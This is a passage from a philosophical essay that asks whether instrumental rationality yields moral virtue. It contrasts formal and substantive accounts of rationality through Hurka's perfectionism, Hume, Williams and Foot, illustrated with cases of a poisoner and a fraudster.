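# Does instrumental rationality yield moral virtue? Formal and substantive accounts of rationality

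## The question and the terms it depends on

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reasoning well is enough to make someone a good person. Some hold that wickedness is always partly a failure of reason, so a fully rational person would also be moral. Others hold that people can use reason equally well for good or bad aims. In *Immorality and Irrationality*, Alex Worsnip describes the usual division, in which Immanuel Kant and his followers connect immorality with irrationality, while David Hume and his followers deny the connection. Much of the disagreement depends on what "rational" means.

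A woman intends to poison her brother-in-law. She hates him and wants him dead, and she expects no inheritance or other benefit. She has read the toxicology, worked out the dose for a man of his weight and estimated her chances of arrest, which she accepts. She does not waver. What, if anything, is irrational about her?

The poisoner wants her brother-in-law's death for its own sake, so it is her final end, and buying the poison is a means to it. Aristotle argued in *Nicomachean Ethics* that agents must have some final end, because otherwise we would choose everything for the sake of something further, and so on infinitely. Instrumental rationality consists in taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a smoker who decides to quit, and for whom it would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time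 around other smokers. Moral virtue is a settled disposition to care about and act for morally good ends for their own sake. The poisoner has plenty of instrumental rationality but, at least where her brother-in-law is concerned, no virtue.

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant observed that the precepts a physician follows to heal and those a poisoner follows to kill are "to this extent of equal worth", since each serves its aim perfectly. He called them imperatives of skill, which apply whether or not the end is good. He added that parents have their children learn many skills because nobody knows what the children will one day want, but commonly neglect to train their judgement about which ends have any worth.

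### The means-end rule

One way in which her planning could go wrong counts as a fault on nearly everybody's view. Suppose she intends to kill him, believes that she must buy the poison in order to do it, and yet does not intend to buy the poison. Philosophers call this means-end incoherence. In general form, an agent is irrational if she

- intends E,
- believes that M is necessary for E, and
- does not intend M.

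"Necessary" needs a more exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives several cases that show why. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and thinks that flying would get her there is not incoherent if she doesn't intend to fly, because she may mean to go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth believes that she must cause pain, but she need not intend the pain, since she can expect the tooth to come out whether or not she intends the pain. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to file the paperwork that will complete the degree. The full version therefore counts an agent as incoherent only if, at a given time, she intends E, believes that she will do E only if she intends M at that time, and does not intend M at that time. A poisoner who could steal the poison instead, or wait until spring, makes no error by staying away from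 the shop today.

Suppose, though, that she must decide now whether to buy the poison. She can comply with the rule either by forming the intention to buy it or by giving up the murder, and the rule favours neither. (Way mentions that an agent could also drop the belief that the means is necessary, but the poisoner has good evidence for that belief, and abandoning it just to be consistent would be a different kind of fault.) Anyone who thinks she should give up the murder needs a premise beyond the rule.

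This result depends on where the "ought" sits in the rule. Way compares two formulations:

- Simple principle: if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, then you ought to do M.
- Wide-scope principle: you ought to make it true that, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, you do M.

The simple principle implies that the poisoner ought to buy the poison merely because she intends to kill someone. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and many find it very implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) adapts a case from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo's attitudes are incoherent, but on Darwall's view it does not follow that Jo has any reason to use a cleaver. The wide-scope principle rules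 out this combination of attitudes without implying that Jo has such a reason.

This view also faces objections. Some philosophers object to treating the ways of complying as equivalent, as if dropping an end were no different from taking the means to it. Others point to agents who cannot give up their intention. If a poisoner can neither abandon her plan nor doubt that she needs the poison, her only way to comply is to buy it, so it seems that she ought to. These are real difficulties for the claim that people *ought* to be coherent, but not for the description of incoherence. The example relies only on that description, by which the woman who has bought the poison and the woman who has given up the murder are equally free of incoherence.

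### Formal and substantive accounts

The means-end rule holds for any end E and any means M, which is why philosophers call it formal. People who disagree about whether an end is worth pursuing can still agree that it is irrational to intend the end and not the means. On a formal account of rationality, how rational an agent is overall likewise depends on how well the agent's beliefs, ends and choices are supported and fit together, not on what the ends are.

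A formal critic can still fault some desires and intentions by reference to others. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe how philosophers in Hume's tradition do this. A desire for leisure, for example, may have to give way if satisfying it would prevent a professional success that matters more to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants health above everything but, out of habit, intends to smoke. His intention to light up fits his intention to smoke, but not what he most wants. On similar grounds, a formal critic could fault a poisoner who cared most about staying out of prison or about her sister's happiness. But the poisoner in the example has already weighed her ends against each other, and the murder would frustrate none that she ranks higher, so a formal critic has no grounds left to fault her.

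On a substantive account, being rational includes recognising and responding to what is good or worth pursuing, and the poisoner fails at that however coherent her plans are. The encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality gives the starker example of a madman who wants more than anything to set off a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes cohere. Theories that base what people ought to do on their desires imply that he ought to intend this, while theories that base it on value independent of those desires presumably imply that he ought not to. Supporters of both can agree that his attitudes cohere and still disagree about whether the worth of a nuclear war affects what he ought to intend.

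Beliefs need separate treatment, because a formal account covers more than consistency. If the poisoner had learned from a horoscope that the powder has no taste, she would be irrational on a formal account too. To decide whether her evidence supports the belief, a critic has to know some chemistry and what she has read, but needs no view about whether anyone should die. A physician trying to save the man would want the same facts. Even Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, gave reason a considerable share in decisions of moral praise, because only reason can instruct us in the tendency of actions and qualities to be useful. (Many recent writers draw the line elsewhere. They speak of *structural* rationality, meaning coherence among an agent's attitudes, and count a badly supported belief as a substantive failing. "Formal" is the wider term.)

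Beliefs about what is good are the disputed case. Suppose the poisoner believes that her brother-in-law's life has no value. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. If they are right, and if evidence or argument can bear on such claims, her belief may be as badly supported as one taken from a horoscope. A theorist who demands good support for every belief is then judging the worth of ends after all. If there are no such truths, her attitude to his life may be just another matter of what she wants.

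This matters because many philosophers also accept a coherence rule on which a person is irrational if she believes that she ought, all things considered, to do something but does not intend to do it. Under that rule, if the poisoner has a well-supported belief that she ought to abandon the murder, she cannot rationally keep both the belief and the plan. A formal theorist can block the argument by requiring support only for beliefs about ordinary matters of fact, but must then explain why other beliefs are exempt.

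### Three claims about rationality and virtue

Hardly anyone denies that wrongdoing is sometimes irrational. Worsnip's example is a person who breaks a promise knowing that the other party will retaliate and wreck her plans. The dispute is over the general claim that rationality yields virtue, which can mean at least three things.

The claim that rationality yields virtue can mean that rationality *entails* virtue, so that no one could be fully rational without being virtuous. A single possible agent who is fully rational but not virtuous would refute this, and the poisoner looks like such an agent. But she refutes it only if a formal account of rationality is correct. On a substantive account she is not fully rational, so describing her more carefully cannot settle whether the entailment holds.

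A different claim is that every agent has a *reason* to be virtuous, whether or not she cares about morality. The poisoner's indifference does not count against this claim, since she may have the reason and ignore it. Whether she is also irrational to ignore it is a separate question, and Worsnip thinks that confusing the two has done damage. His example is an argument by the philosopher Philippa Foot about a man who asks why he should do as morality requires, finds no answer and ignores morality. Foot wrote that such a man "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", and concluded that morality does not give everyone reasons to act. Worsnip objects that this inference switches between two senses of "irrational", because an agent can disregard a good reason without contradicting herself. The objection seems right, though it leaves open whether the man has a reason to be moral.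 Someone who believes that everyone has such reasons also need not call every wrongdoer irrational. A diner who could not have known that her fish contained salmonella is not irrational to eat it, and Worsnip makes a similar exception for people whose moral mistakes come from misleading evidence rather than from carelessness or insensitivity.

How much the reason claim requires depends on how much practical rationality includes. As Way explains, if practical rationality is only instrumental, then being moral is rational only when it is a good means to the agent's ends, and we can easily imagine cases where it is not.

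The third possibility is a claim about *tendency*, that people who become better reasoners usually become more virtuous. This is a causal claim, so imagining a single poisoner can't settle it. It is also largely independent of the entailment claim. Even if perfect rationality guaranteed virtue, a modest improvement in someone's reasoning might bring her no closer to virtue and might only make her a more effective poisoner. Kant thought self-control and sober reflection could do this kind of harm in someone without a good will, because a villain's cold-bloodedness makes him "far more dangerous" and more abominable. Conversely, a strong tendency in actual people would be compatible with a few thoroughly rational villains.

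### Conduct and motive

The poisoner might give up her plan because her neighbour has taken a job at the chemist's and would remember the purchase. She would then leave the man alone, as a virtuous person would, but she would hate him as much as before and return to her plan if the neighbour found other work.

Kant's example is a merchant who charges every customer the same price, even a child, which is good business where trade is brisk. His customers get honest service, but Kant concluded that he acts from self-interest, not from duty or fondness for them. Kant called this kind of conformity to morality contingent and precarious, because motives that are not moral produce right actions now and then but wrong ones more often. One can doubt that they produce wrong actions more often in a well-policed market, but it is harder to doubt that the merchant's honesty depends on circumstances.

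Kant set a stricter standard for motives than the definition of virtue given above. He held that a person who helps others out of natural sympathy deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem, since only action from duty has moral worth. Under the definition above, a settled concern for other people's good is enough, whether it comes from sympathy or duty, but the merchant meets neither this standard nor Kant's.

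An argument can therefore show that honesty is profitable without showing that rational people will be virtuous. It gives any seller who wants to prosper a reason to charge fair prices, but it does not make him care whether they are fair. A customer who sees only the prices cannot tell whether he cares.

### Five answers

There are five positions on the question about the poisoner. Thomas Hurka starts from perfectionism, the theory that the human good consists in developing central human capacities such as reason. Hurka (2021) points out in *Perfectionism* that some versions can also treat virtue as good in itself.

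- Hurka's account: rationality is formal and virtue is a separate good, so she can have a great deal of one and lack the other.
- The Humean view: no final end is irrational in itself, so her hatred may be a moral fault but is not an error of reason.
- The argument from self-interest: if she reasoned well about her own advantage, she would see that it pays to accept moral limits on what she does.
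- The Kantian view: anyone who acts at all takes on a commitment to morality, so her plan conflicts with something she cannot disown.
- The substantive view: a rational agent grasps what is good, and she does not, so she is irrational however well she plans.

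## Hurka: rationality is formal and virtue is a separate good

In his book *Perfectionism* (1993), Hurka argues that humans are essentially rational and that it is good that humans develop what is essential to them, so it is good that they develop their reason. He thinks this argument cannot be extended to morality by showing that just and generous people develop their reason further than thieves do. On his view, the woman who plans to poison her brother-in-law may be exercising an important human capacity very well.

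### From human nature to formal measures

According to the chapter summaries on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, Hurka considers defining human nature by the properties distinctive of humans, by those essential to humans, or by those that are both. He chooses essential properties, meaning those that nothing could lack and still be human, but counts only the ones that depend on humans being living things. This excludes occupying space, which stones do as necessarily as people. He uses this definition to answer critics who say that human nature includes trivial or morally repellent properties.

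Part of what remains is bodily. People have circulatory, digestive and other systems, which work well in a healthy person and better in an athlete. The rest is rationality, which is theoretical when it concerns beliefs and practical when it concerns intentions. Hurka gives the two kinds of rationality roughly equal weight, and physical development less weight than either.

Nearly every adult has beliefs and intentions, though, so the theory needs a way to measure how far a person has developed these capacities. Hurka looks at how many of a person's beliefs and intentions meet certain conditions, and at the quality of each. He argues that anyone who starts from the human essence must measure quality formally, without asking whether the object of a belief or end is worthwhile. On this view, an intention to cure people does not have a higher quality than an intention to hurt them just because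 curing is more worthwhile.

The reasoning seems to be as follows. On this theory, developing rationality is good because rationality is part of what makes us human. Torturers and nurses are equally human, and both form intentions and carry them out. The nurse can score higher only if she exercises this capacity to a higher degree, and having better aims than the torturer does not mean that she does.

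### Extent and hierarchy

One of Hurka's two formal measures is extent: how much space and time, and how many objects, the content of a belief or end covers. The belief that this kettle is boiling covers one object for a few minutes, while the belief that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude covers every mountain on Earth. An intention to eat lunch has less extent than an intention to give a city clean water for fifty years.

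The other measure is hierarchical organisation, which depends on how beliefs or ends support one another. In *Value Theory*, Hurka gives the example of a scientist who uses an abstract physical law to explain many particular phenomena. Knowledge of the law is at the top of a hierarchy, with knowledge of the phenomena below it. A person's ends can have the same structure, with one goal at the top and others below it as means. By this measure, political achievements, carrying out a plan for one's life as a whole, and intricate and challenging activities have special value.

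Games show how little these measures depend on the worth of the goal. Outside a chess game, nobody has reason to care which square a piece of carved wood is on. Yet a strong player organises dozens of moves under a few plans, and those plans under the aim of checkmate. In a later paper, *Games and the Good* (2006), Hurka describes the goal of a game as intrinsically trivial but treats success in games as valuable partly because it is difficult.

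Even formal measures do not leave everything up to the agent. A man whose only end is to stay in bed can satisfy the means-end rule perfectly by intending the few means this end requires. On Hurka's measures, his practical rationality scores very low. It would still score low if he were content, because perfectionists deny that people create value by desiring things. Hurka can therefore criticise a life for being narrow or scattered even when it is coherent, without judging any end to be good or bad.

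### A hospital and a fraud

Suppose two people each spend eight years on a plan that affects the same 2,000 households in six towns. One founds a hospital. The other grew up in the district, hates the people who live there, and runs a fraudulent savings scheme mainly to ruin them.

| | Founder | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Master goal | The 2,000 households have a hospital | The 2,000 households lose their savings |
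| Sub-goal and its three steps | Raise money: find a lead donor, apply for grants, run local appeals | Win trust: rent an office, print false accounts, pay early savers on time |
| Sub-goal and its three steps | Construct the building: buy land, get planning permission, hire a builder | Collect savings: recruit local agents, hold meetings, offer bonuses for large deposits |
| Sub-goal and its three steps | Staff it: appoint a director, recruit doctors, train nurses | Escape: open foreign accounts, move the money in small sums, destroy the records |

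The founder and the fraudster each have one master goal, three sub-goals and nine steps, which makes thirteen ends. A rough score for organisation, used here as an illustration and not taken from Hurka, gives each end one point for every end that serves it, directly or indirectly. The master goal gets 12 points and each sub-goal gets 3, so both plans score 21. Thirteen unconnected ends would score 0. The plans also cover the same people and the same years. If both planners have equally good evidence that their steps will work, and both succeed, they score the same on both formal measures.

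The fraudster's hatred matters to the example because an ordinary swindler's master goal would have less extent than the founder's. The swindler wants to be rich, and other people come into his plan only as means, so his goal concerns one person. His lower score for extent doesn't measure his selfishness, since a hermit whose master goal was to perfect his own memory would score equally low and harms nobody. A swindler could also make up the difference with a more elaborate scheme.

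Hurka's view still implies that the fraudster acts wrongly, though not because of any defect in his rationality. According to the summaries on PhilPeople, the 1993 book defends a consequentialist morality, on which the right act is the one that produces the most good and we should care equally about the development of all people at all times. The households will use their savings for schooling, medicine and plans of their own, so ruining them stunts many people's development. Hurka observes in his encyclopedia entry that perfectionist theories in general account directly for duties to others if they give us as basic a reason to promote other people's perfection as our own.

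### Hurka's cases against Irwin

Hurka's own cases are briefer and come from a dispute with Terence Irwin, a scholar of Aristotle. In *Aristotle's First Principles* (1988), Irwin attributed to Aristotle, and defended, the view that the human good depends on practical rationality as an essential human property. He said that virtues such as friendship and justice "extend" a person's practical reason beyond his own life and activities. A friend deliberates about two lives, so she seems to exercise her reason more widely than someone who deliberates only about her own.

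In a note to *The Three Faces of Flourishing* (1999), Hurka replies with two questions, each built on a case.

If extent is not the only measure of how far someone has developed their rationality, Hurka asks, why couldn't purely self-regarding activities such as research and chess develop it more, on balance, than virtue towards others does? A mathematician who neglects her friends for ten years to finish a proof would deliberate about fewer people than a good friend would, but the organisation of her work may more than make up for it. Someone who wanted only to develop her own rationality might therefore do better to work on the proof than to spend time with her friends, so the value of rationality does not reliably favour friendship.

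In the case of malice, Hurka accepts for the sake of argument Irwin's view that only extent matters. He asks why a malicious attempt to cause other people pain does not increase a person's rationality just as much. A torturer also has to think about someone else's life, including what his victim fears and how long she can hold out, and he may think about it more closely than most friends would. This case is more damaging because it concerns vice rather than neglect and uses Irwin's own measure.

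Irwin could answer the questions in both cases by denying that "extent" means what Hurka takes it to mean. He might say that deliberation extends to another person, in the relevant sense, only when one gives weight to that person's interests. The torturer would then fail the test, but because Irwin had defined extension as a kind of concern for others, and the appeal to rationality was supposed to support that concern.

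### Emptiness or circularity

These cases suggest a dilemma for anyone who hopes to derive virtue from rationality. On a formal account of rationality, the founder and the fraudster are equally rational, so the derivation fails. The founder is more rational on a substantive account, but only because the theorist has already assumed that it is good to care for the sick and bad to ruin people.

Hurka makes the two halves of this argument separately in *The Three Faces of Flourishing*. His questions to Irwin show how a formal measure leaves virtue out. He makes the charge of circularity in a different note, about human nature. Jennifer Whiting and Martha Nussbaum had argued that the concept of human nature is partly evaluative, so that beliefs about the human good help to determine what belongs to it. Hurka objects, as he says several critics had before him, that if a property belongs to human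 nature only because developing it is good, then the fact that it belongs to human nature cannot explain why developing it is good. The same objection applies to rationality if a theorist counts compassion as rational only because compassion is good.

A defender of the derivation could respond to the formal half of Hurka's argument by looking for better formal measures. Hurka does some of this himself in a chapter of his 1993 book, which connects extent and hierarchical organisation to the value of political action, co-operation and love. People who work together can pursue larger and more intricate goals than any of them could alone, so the formal measures favour some activities that we also admire morally. But swindlers co-operate too, and an efficient gang does so better than many groups with good aims. The connection therefore shows at most that rational development and decent conduct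 tend to go together.

The charge of circularity does not apply to every substantive explanation of the founder's case. A substantive theorist explains nothing if she says that health is good because rational people value it, and that they are rational because they value what is good. But she could take the goodness of health as given and say that the founder's concern for people's health is good because it is a rational response to that goodness. This account is not circular, but it explains only why virtue is good.

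The dilemma therefore works against theories that try to derive all value from rationality. It refutes Aristotle, for whom practical wisdom includes a correct grasp of good ends, only if he was also trying to explain what makes those ends good. Antti Kauppinen's rival version of perfectionism also needs to be examined separately. Hurka's own later account of virtue takes other goods as given, so he can hardly object when another theory does the same. Unlike the substantive theorist, he does not describe the right response to those goods as part of rationality.

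### Virtue as loving the good

The 1993 theory implies that the founder should open her hospital, but not that her concern for the patients has value of its own, since someone as self-interested as Kant's merchant could have opened the same hospital. To show that her concern has such value, Hurka needs an account of virtue, which he develops in *Virtue, vice and value* (2001). Franz Brentano, G. E. Moore, Hastings Rashdall and W. D. Ross held earlier versions of this account.

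The account starts from things that are good or evil independently of virtue. Hurka (2010), in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, uses pleasure and knowledge as his sample goods and pain and false belief as his sample evils. It then adds that some attitudes to these things are themselves good or evil:

- To love a good for itself is virtuous, as when a benevolent person wants someone else to be happy.
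- To hate an evil for itself is virtuous, as when a compassionate person wants someone's pain to end.
- To love an evil for itself is vicious, as when a malicious person enjoys someone's pain.
- To hate a good for itself is vicious, as when an envious person wants to destroy someone's happiness.

"Love" here covers desiring a thing, pursuing it and taking pleasure in it. A virtuous person need not think about goodness. Someone who wants to know how bees navigate, simply out of curiosity, already loves knowledge in this sense.

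This account distinguishes the founder from the fraudster by their attitudes to suffering. She wants sick people to suffer less, so her attitude to an evil is negative, as it should be. He wants 2,000 households to suffer and will enjoy it when they do. Their plans are equally well organised, but that does not affect the verdict. Right acts can still come from vicious motives. In a case that Hurka takes from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a prosecutor acts from personal malice against a defendant whose imprisonment will prevent crimes.

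Another part of Hurka's theory explains why an ordinary swindler, who hates nobody, is still vicious. Hurka says that people ideally care about things in proportion to their value. Someone who can produce either of two pleasures, one ten times greater than the other, would ideally want the greater one ten times as much. Falling slightly short of this ideal, for example by caring only four times as much about a pain that is five times worse, is not a vice. But it is viciously selfish to care much more about one's own mild pleasure than about the vastly greater pleasure of others, as the swindler does when he ruins a district for a more comfortable retirement.

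Hurka uses the same idea to explain why virtuous people usually act rightly. He imagines a woman who cares 30 per cent more about her own good than about anyone else's. If she must choose between nine units of good for herself and ten for another person, she counts her nine as 11.7 and wrongly takes them. If she could have only seven, she counts them as 9.1 and lets the other person have the ten. So a fairly virtuous person who knows the relevant facts acts rightly a fair amount of the time, and an ideally virtuous person who knows all of them always does.

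That condition about knowing the facts gives theoretical rationality a role in good conduct. Suppose the founder builds on land where the water is contaminated. If she had good evidence that it was clean, she acted wrongly through bad luck, and her motives were no worse for it. If the test results were available at the town hall and she never looked, Hurka would say her motives were less than ideal, because people who really care about a good or an evil also want to find out about it. Virtue therefore requires some care in forming beliefs. That care does not guarantee virtue, since the fraudster may investigate everything relevant to his scheme without coming to care about his victims.

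Hurka's verdict on the fraudster's skill may be harder to accept. He holds that malicious pleasure is good as pleasure and evil as malicious, with the evil usually outweighing the good, and he says achievement should be treated the same way. The fraud would be good in one respect, as a difficult and well-organised achievement. Many people will feel the organisation makes it worse. Hurka can agree that it makes the results worse, because a clumsier man would have ruined fewer people, and still hold that the skill has some value in itself.

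Hurka thinks that virtue and vice are lesser values than their objects, so a sadist's pleasure in someone's pain is less evil than the pain. If pleasure can be as good as pain is evil, a sufficiently intense sadistic pleasure could be good on balance. He avoids this by suggesting an upper limit on how good any pleasure can be, but not on how evil a pain can be. An intricate enough fraud raises the same problem, and a similar limit on the value of achievement would solve it, though this would require another adjustment to the theory.

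Aristotelians reject the claim that virtue is a lesser value. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends their view that virtue's value differs in kind from the impersonal goodness consequentialists attribute to states of affairs, and is in some sense greater. Hurka also disagrees with Aristotle about character. He sees no reason to think a kind act is less good because it is out of character, so even the fraudster's single afternoon of pity would have value. His account therefore doesn't require the settled disposition that the usual definition of virtue does. Neither dispute affects the founder, whose concern has lasted for years, and neither would make the fraudster any less rational.

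A more relevant challenge comes from a view that Hurka says most theorists of value share, that what is good is what it is correct to love and what people have reason to desire. If so, the fraudster's attitudes are incorrect, and he has reason to want the opposite of what he wants. A substantive theorist will ask why that is not a failure of rationality. Hurka can answer that it is a vice and that, as Worsnip pointed out against Foot, someone can ignore a reason without being incoherent. That answer is consistent, but it relies on the formal account of rationality and gives those who reject that account no reason to adopt it.

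### Is the theory fitted to the answers?

The formal account depends on perfectionism, which has its own critics. Von Kriegstein (2024), in *Perfection and Success*, criticizes an argument that recent perfectionists have often used. They start from a list of things that people generally agree make a life go well, such as knowledge and achievement, and recommend perfectionism because it explains what the items have in common. He replies that the theory yields a plausible list only if its supporters consult the list while building the theory. They choose which capacities count as central, and what counts as developing them, to get the results they want. The fit is then no evidence that the theory is true.

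He supports this with knowledge and achievement, the examples that ought to suit perfectionists best. A person who reasons impeccably from misleading evidence can end up with a false belief. She has exercised her theoretical rationality as well as someone with sound evidence, but she lacks knowledge. For achievement, von Kriegstein describes two equally outstanding women who apply to the same university in successive years with equally strong applications. The university admits one and rejects the other only because it reserved unusually many places for rowers in the second year. Only one of them has achieved something, yet they seem to have developed their capacities equally. Similarly, the founder's planning would have been no worse if her hospital had burned down the night before it opened.

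When Hurka considered a related objection in 1993, he suggested that humans are "essentially situated" in the world, which would help explain why successful relations with the world matter. Von Kriegstein answers that being situated is not a capacity anyone can exercise, and that people whose plans fail are just as situated in the world as those whose plans succeed. His reply seems right, unless one already assumes that success is better.

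Even so, the main objection does not apply to Hurka as it does to others. Von Kriegstein acknowledges that it works only against defences of perfectionism that appeal to its attractive results, and that Hurka argues for the theory directly in the first part of his book. Someone with independent grounds for thinking it good to develop human nature may reasonably use judgements about particular goods to fill in the details. Hurka does this when he chooses knowledge as the most valuable of several plausible readings of what it means to exercise theoretical rationality to a high degree.

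This reply opens the argument about virtue to an objection. If Hurka may use judgements of value to choose between readings of theoretical rationality, a critic can ask why he may not do the same for practical rationality and choose a reading on which the fraudster scores badly. Hurka would have to say that only some readings are plausible accounts of exercising a capacity to a high degree, and that "plans well for good ends" is not one of them. A substantive theorist thinks it is. But Hurka has plainly not adjusted his measures to get a welcome answer about fraud. Von Kriegstein notes that critics expect perfectionist lists to include "sophisticated torturing procedures" unless someone adjusts the theory to exclude them, and Hurka's formal measures do give the torturer credit for his planning.

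Von Kriegstein doubts that the direct argument will persuade people. He suspects that if we discovered that discriminating against outsiders was a central human capacity, few people would conclude that it was good to develop it. Hurka could question whether any such capacity is essential to humans, but the example makes it hard to be sure that developing human nature is good whatever that nature includes. Someone who gives up perfectionism for this reason loses Hurka's explanation of why rationality is valuable, but can still keep the comparison between the founder and the fraudster, because it needs only the formal account of what rationality is.

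## The Humean view that no final end is irrational in itself

Hurka reaches his verdict on the fraudster through a theory of the human good, but Humeans reach much the same verdict without one. They hold that nobody is irrational merely because of what she wants for its own sake. By reasoning, a person can correct her beliefs, work out how to get what she wants, and change the desires that depend on her beliefs.

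### Hume on reason and passion

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise* (1739–40), Hume describes reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood. A belief is true if it agrees with the facts or, in mathematics, with the relations between ideas. A passion, which is Hume's word for a desire or emotion, doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false. In an earlier section, *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he compares being angry with being thirsty, sick or more than five foot high, which don't represent anything either. If only what is true or false can conflict with reason, passions can't.

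Hume allows that people loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as it would if the poisoner hated her brother-in-law for a theft that never happened. They also do so when the person acting on it chooses means that won't work, such as a harmless powder. Even then, he says, the mistake is strictly in the judgement and not in the passion. Where there is no such mistake, reason has nothing to correct. Hume concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, to accept total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good. On his view reason supports self-interest no more than it supports hatred, so he isn't defending selfishness.

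Hume denies that vice is a kind of false judgement. He imagines a man who mistakes a disagreeable fruit for a delicious one and then goes the wrong way about reaching it. The man has made both of the errors that can affect an action, yet nobody would call him wicked. Hume admits that a mistake about what is right may be a vice, but only if there is already a right and wrong to be mistaken about. He challenges moral realists, who think there is, to say which relation between things makes an act wrong. Parricide can't be wrong just because a child destroys what gave it life, since a sapling does the same when it outgrows and kills the parent oak.

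Hume also argues that moral convictions can't come from reason alone, because they move people to act and reason alone never does. One objection is that people often feel reason restraining them. He answers that they are feeling a calm passion, such as benevolence or love of life, which can guide conduct with so little disturbance that people mistake it for reasoning.

Hume goes too far when he says that an angry person's emotion refers to no object, since the poisoner hates one particular man and wants him to die. Most Humeans now accept that desires are about things, and appeal instead to a difference between desire and belief. If the man is alive, anyone who believes he is dead is mistaken, whereas someone who wants him dead merely has an unsatisfied desire. This seems right, and it shows that desires aren't false, but not that only falsehood can make an attitude irrational. Terror of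 a spider that one knows to be harmless seems irrational even if it involves no false belief, because there is no reason to be terrified. A critic can say that the poisoner likewise has no good reason to want the man dead, and every reason to leave him alone. To answer this objection, a Humean needs an account of reasons.

### Williams: reasons must connect with what the agent cares about

Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, gives such an account. He calls everything that moves a person her subjective motivational set. It includes her desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to value things. These need not be selfish. She has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from that set, could lead her to want to do it.

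Even on this view, a desire does not always give a reason to act on it. A man who wants a gin and tonic, and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin, has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. Deliberation also involves more than finding means. People work out how to fit several aims together by doing one before another, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more, or settle what would count as an entertaining evening. They can also imagine an outcome more vividly and find that they no longer want it. If picturing her sister at the funeral would make the poisoner lose her wish to kill, she may already have a reason to stop. Williams's view implies that she has no such reason only if no reflection of this kind would move her, and he warns that we can seldom be confident of that about anyone.

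Williams's test case is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from what he cares about would lead him to enlist. If he had a reason to enlist anyway, it would be what Williams calls an external reason. Williams argues against such reasons as follows.

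- If something is a reason for a person to act, then she could act for that reason, and it would help to explain what she did.
- A reason that holds whatever Owen cares about can't by itself explain anything he does. He would at least have to believe in it.
- If he came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, he would acquire a new motivation, and his family's rhetoric could bring that about. But someone who believes in external reasons must mean that he would acquire it by deliberating correctly.
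- Correct deliberation has to start from something he already cares about. If it could lead him from there to the army, he had an internal reason all along, and if it couldn't, nothing supports the claim that he would be irrational to refuse.

Williams thinks we can sensibly call someone cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, and say that it would be better if the person changed. But he calls it "bluff" to add that the person is irrational when nothing that person cares about counts against the conduct. He says the trouble with people who care only about themselves "is not characteristically irrationality". He doesn't think that people who act from a sense of fairness are irrational either.

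Philosophers disagree about how the argument works, and Stephen Finlay suggests in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* that they have widely misunderstood it. On the reading given here, it depends mostly on the last step. An opponent can say that someone who deliberates correctly comes to see that her victim's life matters, whatever she cared about beforehand. Williams would ask what makes that change an exercise of reason rather than a conversion. He admits that there is no sharp line between the two, but thinks this is a problem only for people who want to accuse others of irrationality. That seems fair as a point about the burden of proof. But an opponent who could describe how reasoning alone produces the change would meet his challenge, and the argument doesn't show that nobody can.

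### Foot: morality and etiquette

Kant held that moral requirements bind people whatever they want. Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), agrees that a person can't escape a moral "should" by showing that he doesn't care. We withdraw our advice about which train a traveller should take home if we learn that he is going elsewhere, but we don't withdraw a moral judgement when we learn that the person doesn't care about it.

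Foot points out that rules of etiquette are just as hard to escape. Under these rules, someone who receives an invitation written in the third person should reply in the third person, even if he thinks the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't take it back on learning that the man is resigning tomorrow. Yet hardly anyone thinks that these rules give a person who doesn't care about them a reason to obey. So the way we use "should" doesn't prove that morality gives everyone reasons, and anyone who thinks morality does must say what else is special about it. Foot suspects that the sense of being bound comes largely from strict moral teaching. People can feel as if they are falling when they are not, and the feeling that they "have to" be moral may be an illusion of the same kind.

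Foot's comparison defeats an argument from grammar, but it does not rule out the view that other people's suffering gives everyone a reason to act while the wording of invitations does not. Foot tried to rule it out by defining irrational actions as those that defeat the agent's own purposes. Worsnip rejects this definition, and Foot herself abandoned the position in later work.

Her account of virtue is more durable. Kant worried that people who act morally only because of what they want would be moral by accident, like his merchant. Foot answers that he took all such wants to be, at bottom, wants for one's own pleasure or happiness. A charitable person wants other people to be well off, so it is no accident that helping them serves that end. An honest person may care about living openly with his neighbours. If such people ask whether they *ought* to care, Foot says, the answer is yes by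 the standards of morality, but that answer isn't why they care. She compares them to volunteers, and recalls that only shared devotion to the city kept the citizens of Leningrad holding out through the siege. Humeans can therefore accept moral virtue, and deny only that people who lack it must be reasoning badly.

### The tormentor and the benefactor

We can use decision theory to check part of this claim exactly. Take a tormentor who cares only about how many people he hurts. He prefers ten victims to five and five to none, and he is indifferent between five victims for certain and an even chance of ten or none. If we assign ten victims a utility of 1 and none a utility of 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so five victims must also have a utility of 0.5. These utilities represent only his preferences, including those among gambles, and don't measure happiness or benefit.

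John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that numbers of this kind can represent the preferences of anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. Such a person always prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is. Textbooks usually give four axioms.

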